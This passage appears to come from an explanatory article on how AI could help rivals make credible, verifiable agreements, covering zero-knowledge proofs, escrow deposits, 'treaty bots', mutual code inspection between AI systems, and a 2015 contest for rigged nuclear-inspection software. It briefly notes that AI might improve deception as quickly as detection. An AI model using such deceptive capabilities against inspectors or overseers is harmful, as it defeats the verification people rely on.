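
AI and related technology could help with both problems Fearon identified. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such methods might one day let a state prove it could survive a surprise attack without revealing how.

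Governments could make their promises more credible by placing large deposits in escrow, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. In the example where a cheat gains 6 points, a deposit of more than 2 points would make cheating unprofitable if inspectors were certain to detect the cheating and the cheat could not seize the deposit. Rivals might also build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement automatically, much like the shared AI that Wiblin suggested.

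But each side would have to trust the equipment. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for a nuclear inspection device that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could make the device identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country using it could pretend to dismantle weapons it was secretly keeping.

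Millidge suggests that AI systems might avoid this problem if they could inspect one another's code. Assadi is doubtful, because systems like today's might not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. AI might also improve deception as quickly as detection.

Greater wealth could make rivals readier to compromise. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that rich countries are more tempting to rob, but their people also have less use for what they could steal. If the second effect is stronger, prosperous societies would have little reason to risk a war. The argument depends on people wanting extra wealth less as they get richer, which might not be true of machines or of leaders who want power for its own sake.

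How well AI could verify an agreement would also depend on what the agreement limited. Satellites can spot a new factory, but one that makes household robots might also be able to make military ones. Payments to people would probably be easier to check, because millions of recipients would notice if the money stopped and could tell inspectors, as long as they were free to speak.
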